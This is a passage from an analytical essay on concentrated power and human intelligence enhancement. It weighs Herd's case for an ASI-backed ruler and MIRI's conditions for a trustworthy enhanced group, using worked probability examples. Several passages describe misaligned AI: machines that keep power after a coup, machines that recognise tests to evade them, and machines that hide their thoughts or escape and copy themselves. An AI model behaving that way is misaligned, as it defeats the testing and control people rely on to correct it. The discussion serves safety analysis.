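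The weak step is the assumption that a coup would prevent an AI takeover that would otherwise happen. Plotters would need machines to act for them while most humans opposed them, so they would have few people to keep the machines in check. Misaligned machines would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for themselves. If the machines handed it over instead, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway, so the coup would mostly have replaced a future in which nobody took over.

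### Would secure power make a ruler kinder?

Davidson mentions one reason for hope about human rulers. Selfish people often treat others badly because they gain by it, and someone who already rules a world of plenty has little left to gain. In 2026, the alignment researcher Seth Herd developed this into a much bolder argument in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. Herd assumes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) does whatever its ruler tells it.

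Herd thinks power has corrupted people in the past because it was never secure. A king might see his family tortured if he lost his throne, his courtiers lied to him, and he needed his subjects' labour. Many of the disasters under dictators also came from incompetence. Herd cites a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he badly damaged production for years. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could get honest advice, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Herd thinks most people have more empathy than sadism and would become better over centuries of this security. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent.

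These estimates are guesses, as Herd more or less says. He also argues that Russian nobles mistreated serfs mainly for profit and seldom from sadism, but everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models. A reader summed up his case as "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and objected that a noble who ruins a family for a small profit shows how little he cares about them. Herd replied that even a little concern would be enough if generosity required no sacrifice. That seems right about food and houses but less convincing about freedom, because a ruler who enjoys being obeyed loses something when people stop obeying.

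In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one*, a debate between Herd and a writer known as cousin_it, one commenter questioned whether comfort improves people at all. Moral progress often starts with some discomfort, and a ruler with endless entertainment might never feel any. Herd's argument needs the ruler to ask eventually for help in becoming wiser, but he might first ask for something that changes him for the worse. Suppose that on any given day he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of asking for wisdom. Left alone for a century, he would have a 97 per cent chance of doing so. But if he also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of adopting some ideology or pleasure that ends his curiosity for good, the chance that wisdom comes first is

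0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 9 per cent

Another commenter pointed out that many physically safe people still worry constantly about what others think of them, so a dictator might reshape the culture to keep everyone's opinion of him high. Herd agreed that this was a real concern. He also accepted that malevolent people, whom he thinks make up less than 1 per cent of humanity, are more common among the powerful.

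Herd fears that if everyone had an AI able to design new weapons and build better AIs, the most vicious person would eventually use one to destroy or conquer the rest. Preventing this might require watching everybody, which would put power back into a few hands. He still doesn't recommend a dictator as the best plan. cousin_it replied that defences also improve with technology, so taking over the world will keep getting harder in some ways and easier in others, and that a small group of overlords is a much more certain danger. Herd later said the two of them probably agreed that nobody should build a superintelligence that simply obeys its owners, and that they would prefer one with good values of its own, or none at all.

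## Could an enhanced group be made trustworthy?

If a takeover by either humans or machines could be a disaster, anyone who wants to enhance people has to explain why the enhanced group wouldn't attempt one. On the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI says it expects the problem to be manageable if the members are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. MIRI admits that this might not be easy, but thinks it would be more feasible than making an inscrutable machine safe. The conditions are sensible, but some of them conflict with each other.

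### Choosing kind people

Selection would help a great deal, but probably not enough on its own. Suppose that 5 per cent of candidates have a dangerous trait, for instance a ruthlessness that would lead them to seize power if they could. A test catches 80 per cent of these people and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of everybody else. Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 of the 50 dangerous ones pass, along with 855 of the other 950. The dangerous share of those accepted is

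10 ÷ (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2 per cent

If the programme needs 50 people, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is

1 − 0.9884⁵⁰ ≈ 44 per cent

Without the test, it would be 92 per cent. A second, equally good test that was independent of the first would reduce it to 12 per cent. But tests of character are rarely independent, since a charming liar who fools one interviewer will probably fool the next. The dangerous people who got through would also tend to be the best liars among the candidates, and the programme would then make them cleverer.

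Visible altruism is a weak test because people can fake it, and Yudkowsky's sincere reformer would pass it without faking. A long record of unrewarded kindness, such as years of caring for a difficult relative, would be better evidence. But it would still only show how someone behaves without power, and honesty seemed to give the Swiss students little protection from the effects of extra power.

The figure of 5 per cent might also be too low. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that because there are good reasons to be cautious about enhancement, the people who use it anyway may be unusually reckless, overconfident or willing to break norms. If 15 per cent of candidates were dangerous, a group chosen with the same test would have an 85 per cent chance of including at least one dangerous person. The field's most famous pioneer, the biophysicist He Jiankui, was willing to break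 norms. According to Mother Jones (2026), he defied a Chinese prohibition to create the gene-edited twins he announced in 2018, went to prison for it, and later returned to embryo research at a private laboratory with secretive funding.

A more basic obstacle is that a programme can't interview embryos to judge their character. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most feasible way to raise intelligence by a large amount is probably reprogenetics, meaning technology that affects a future child's genes. Writing as TsviBT (2026), in *New cause area*, he adds that personality seems significantly harder to model genetically than intelligence, at least for now. A programme could interview adults, but it would then have to enhance them with a drug, an implant or something similar, and he considers those methods speculative and in some cases quite dangerous. Researchers can study how genes relate to ability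 in living people, but they can't learn how a new brain drug affects human creativity without trying it on somebody.

The programme could avoid this problem by enhancing many children and choosing among them as adults. But the people it turned away would be enhanced too. If it enhanced 1,000 children, 50 of whom (5 per cent) had the dangerous trait, and later hired 50 people who passed the test, about 49 of the 50 with the trait would be living outside the institution.

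The commenter who feared "unaligned" superintelligent humans proposed that a charity offer free cognitive enhancement to anyone who also accepted a moral enhancement. No moral enhancement is known to work reliably in healthy people, so for now the charity would have nothing to require. Even if one existed, rich people could avoid the condition by paying for the cognitive treatment themselves.

Somebody would also have to decide which traits counted as good. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, Benson-Tilsen argues that the central mistake of eugenics is the belief that society can agree on good and bad traits and should ensure that children are born with the good ones. He wants parents to make these choices independently, without state involvement. He also opposes research to improve a polygenic score for obedience, though he notes that traits parents reasonably want might be slightly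 correlated with obedience. Given what governments did with eugenics, this caution seems wise. But it means that no programme could require parents to choose kinder children, although they could do so if they wanted to.

### Raising intelligence slowly

Slow enhancement gives other people time to notice if something has gone wrong. An adult could pause after each small improvement while friends and psychologists looked for changes in character. A child enhanced as an embryo gets the whole improvement at once, so going slowly would mean waiting to see how one generation turned out before enhancing the next one further.

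Making an enhanced group trustworthy could take decades. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected that a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood safely before anyone attempted a gain of even 20 to 30 IQ points, and guessed that this would take about fifty years. Another participant thought strong genetic enhancement could be technically possible within five or ten years with perhaps $200 million to $1 billion, but the children would then have to grow up.

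The delay matters because MIRI's plan needs governments to keep frontier AI development shut down in the meantime. Suppose that such a ban has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year. The chance that it lasts 25 years is

0.98²⁵ ≈ 60 per cent

and the chance that it lasts 50 years is only about 36 per cent. Waiting another generation might make the enhanced group more trustworthy, but in this example it would also make it much more likely that the group arrived too late.

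It is also unclear how far enhancement should go. MIRI talks about modest enhancement, and a person of average intelligence who gained 50 IQ points would be about as clever as many scientists working today. Benson-Tilsen's target is seven standard deviations, or 105 points. He explains in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that he stops there because changing how humans are created has many possible downsides, so going further would be an unnecessary risk. MIRI's reassurance that enhanced people would have the same emotions as everyone else is much easier to believe about people who gained 50 points than about people who gained 105.

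### An institution that can check its members

MIRI's remaining condition is meant to address what economists call principal-agent problems. These arise when someone acts on another person's behalf but has different interests and knows more about the work. For example, a patient can't easily tell whether a dentist's filling was necessary. Enhancement would make these problems worse, because the enhanced researchers would know more than their supervisors and be better at explaining away anything suspicious.

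Some work is easier to check than to do. A computer can verify a sufficiently detailed mathematical proof however clever its author is. If the researchers could prove that their design for a machine was safe, their supervisors might not have to trust them. But a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. Somebody would still have to judge whether the assumptions described the real machine, and whether the researchers had chosen a good goal for it.

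Good incentives may also be hard to provide. Benson-Tilsen points out that society usually rewards people for quick, visible results, but not for deciding against building something dangerous. AI companies can offer a lot of money and prestige, and they might be especially good at recruiting enhanced people. MIRI would avoid this by closing the companies first, but the institution would then be the most tempting place to build a superintelligence. Its members might also think the rest of the world was so badly run that they felt entitled to overhaul it.

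### Should everyone have access?

Choosing altruistic people to enhance requires somebody to control who gets enhanced, which Benson-Tilsen thinks would be mostly unworkable and ethically fraught. He wants enhancement to be legal, cheap and available to anyone.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that a society usually restrains wrongdoers because a strong majority disapproves of what they do. If only a few people can get a technology that makes its users more powerful, wrongdoers may capture it, or the few may start to behave badly because nobody else can stop them. If everyone can get it, the majority also becomes better at restraining wrongdoers.

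This is a good argument about domination but a weaker one about destruction. A majority can resist a would-be tyrant, but it can't recall a released virus. Benson-Tilsen thinks extra intelligence would still help good people more, because doing good usually requires more ideas than doing harm. Anyone can cut a patient open, for example, but healing one takes a surgeon's knowledge. Persson and Savulescu started from much the same premise, that harm is easier, and concluded that cognitive enhancement was dangerous. The disagreement depends largely on whether people who want to cause a catastrophe already know how to. If some have failed only because they weren't clever enough, enhancement could help them succeed.

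Access would also be unequal at first, even if everyone involved meant to share. Benson-Tilsen expects equal access only after the expensive early stages of development. If clinics produced 1,000 enhanced children in the first year and doubled the number every year, it would take 17 years to enhance every newborn, since about 130 million babies are born each year. By then, the oldest enhanced children would be nearly adults. Even with this very fast growth, a small early cohort would have a long head start.

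The people funding the early stages of human enhancement are unrepresentative of humanity. Mother Jones names Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen among the backers of companies trying to optimise children genetically, and notes that they are also heavily invested in AI. The United States bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, so private investors largely control its direction. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* recommends open science, licensing and anti-trust law to stop a few owners from controlling the technology.

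Benson-Tilsen lists ways an early cohort could go wrong, though he doesn't believe everything on the list. The cohort's members might be more capable without being wiser. They might form a close community, make the same mistakes and stop noticing one another's flaws. Other people might trust them too much, and being the cleverest people around might make them overconfident about when breaking rules was justified. If society persecuted them, they might become selfish or nihilistic.

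In the discussion of TsviBT's post, the commenter titotal objected that the inventors of a technology don't get to decide how people use it. If Bulgarians embraced enhancement and Romanians banned it, titotal expected Bulgarians to treat Romanians as inferiors, as groups that considered themselves genetically superior have done before. Benson-Tilsen replied, much as Bostrom had, that there would be no clear line between enhanced children and everyone else, though he hadn't investigated this worry. His answer is more convincing for neighbours in one country than for two countries with different laws, where the border would clearly divide the two groups.

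### Cleverness without judgement

A group could be untrustworthy without being malicious if its members had bad judgement. Benson-Tilsen hopes intelligence would help with judgement too. Anyone who understands infection recoils from a needle that has just been in an HIV-positive patient, even though the virus is invisible. He thinks sufficiently clever AI researchers would feel the danger of their own work just as vividly, although he accepts that even very clever people can deceive themselves.

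Wei Dai disagreed in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Dai estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (a figure Dai later lowered), yet almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger from AI. Dai concluded that strategic competence, roughly the ability to notice what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement could create harder problems without making humanity better at choosing which ones to work on. The reply tentatively suggested that enhancement would probably still be very valuable, but that good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture for the children to grow up in would be valuable too.

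Dai's evidence is weaker than it looks, because almost nobody at any level of intelligence works on this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on it and 100 of them have an IQ above 145. That is about 1 in 110,000 people above 145, compared with about 1 in 9 million of everyone else. People above that threshold would be roughly 80 times as likely to work on the problem, even though almost none of them did.

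But a 1 in 110,000 chance is still tiny. Dai's objection is therefore serious for open access, because most enhanced people would presumably pursue ordinary careers, some of them in building AI. It is less serious for MIRI, whose institution would hire people specifically to work on the danger, though those people would still need enough judgement to recognise when they had failed.

### Safeguards against people and against machines

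Developers can copy a machine, test the copies thousands of times, inspect its workings, retrain it if it fails and switch it off if retraining doesn't help. No decent government would do these things to an enhanced person, who would have a right to refuse them all.

Repeated testing is a large advantage. Suppose that an agent does something terrible on 1 in every 1,000 occasions when it could get away with it. In 10,000 tests, developers would almost certainly catch a machine like this at least once. A person might face 50 such temptations while someone was secretly watching, and the chance of catching that person would be

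1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

The advantage disappears if the machine can recognise a test. Inspection doesn't yet solve this problem. Mother Jones quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that developers couldn't rule out dangerous behaviour because they didn't understand their models' internal mechanisms. Benson-Tilsen says that if a machine is smarter than its makers, "you cannot tell what it's thinking, because it could hide its thoughts", and this is also true of a person smarter than their supervisors.

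The main protection against enhanced people is that they are slow, mortal and few. A group of fifty could grow only by raising more, which would take about twenty years. A machine that escaped human control might make 10,000 copies of itself in a day and be far more capable than any enhanced human. Everyone else would therefore probably have more time to respond to a bad human group than to a machine.

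These limits might not last. The transhumanist philosophy popular among wealthy technologists also aims to extend human life, perhaps indefinitely. Emulations could be free of all three limits at once, yet they would have the same claim as a person not to be edited or switched off.

Adults who volunteered for enhancement could agree to some restrictions, such as monitored communications, public bank accounts and a fixed term in the job. People enhanced as embryos would not have agreed to the enhancement or the restrictions. Treating them as suspects from birth would be unfair, and might well produce the resentment the restrictions were meant to guard against.

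### Dividing power

An institution could limit what any member can do alone, instead of trying to ensure that every member is good. For example, it could require several people to approve anything irreversible, as some armed forces do before launching a nuclear weapon. The following table shows the chance that a group of 50 contains enough dangerous members to seize control, assuming the same test and the same 5 per cent of dangerous candidates as before.

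| Members needed to seize control | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 44% |
| Three | 46% | 2% |
| Five | 10% | 0.03% |

Requiring three people to sign off instead of one does about as much good as the test of character, and requiring five does considerably more. Using both safeguards works far better than using either alone. Requiring another signature is also easier than making the test more accurate.

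The table assumes that dangerous members can recruit only one another, which is too optimistic. Most of the policemen at Józefów had not volunteered to murder anyone, but they took part anyway. A very persuasive member of an enhanced group might likewise win over several decent colleagues. AI could also replace the colleagues a dangerous member would otherwise need to recruit. Some of the people whose approval is required should therefore come from outside the group, and the rule should also cover control of the machines.

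Dividing power between rival groups is riskier than dividing it within one institution. In a discussion about why the head of an AI company would struggle to slow down, Wei Dai pointed out that spreading AI among more owners would leave them all competing in the same markets. Dai was unsure whether concentrated power was good or bad in itself, and thought safety would require international agreements or government regulation to override the market.

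Rivalry could undermine MIRI's conditions in the same way. The commenter who suggested free moral enhancement feared that dictatorships would impose useful traits on their citizens and that democracies would feel forced to follow. A country in that position would probably give up slow enhancement first, since its rivals would overtake it while it waited. Benson-Tilsen doubts that dictatorships would do much, because they could already force couples to screen embryos and, as far as he knows, don't. But he accepts that the temptation would grow as the technology improved. He suggests an international rule that no regime may coerce its subjects to have particular personality traits, though he admits it might be hard to implement.
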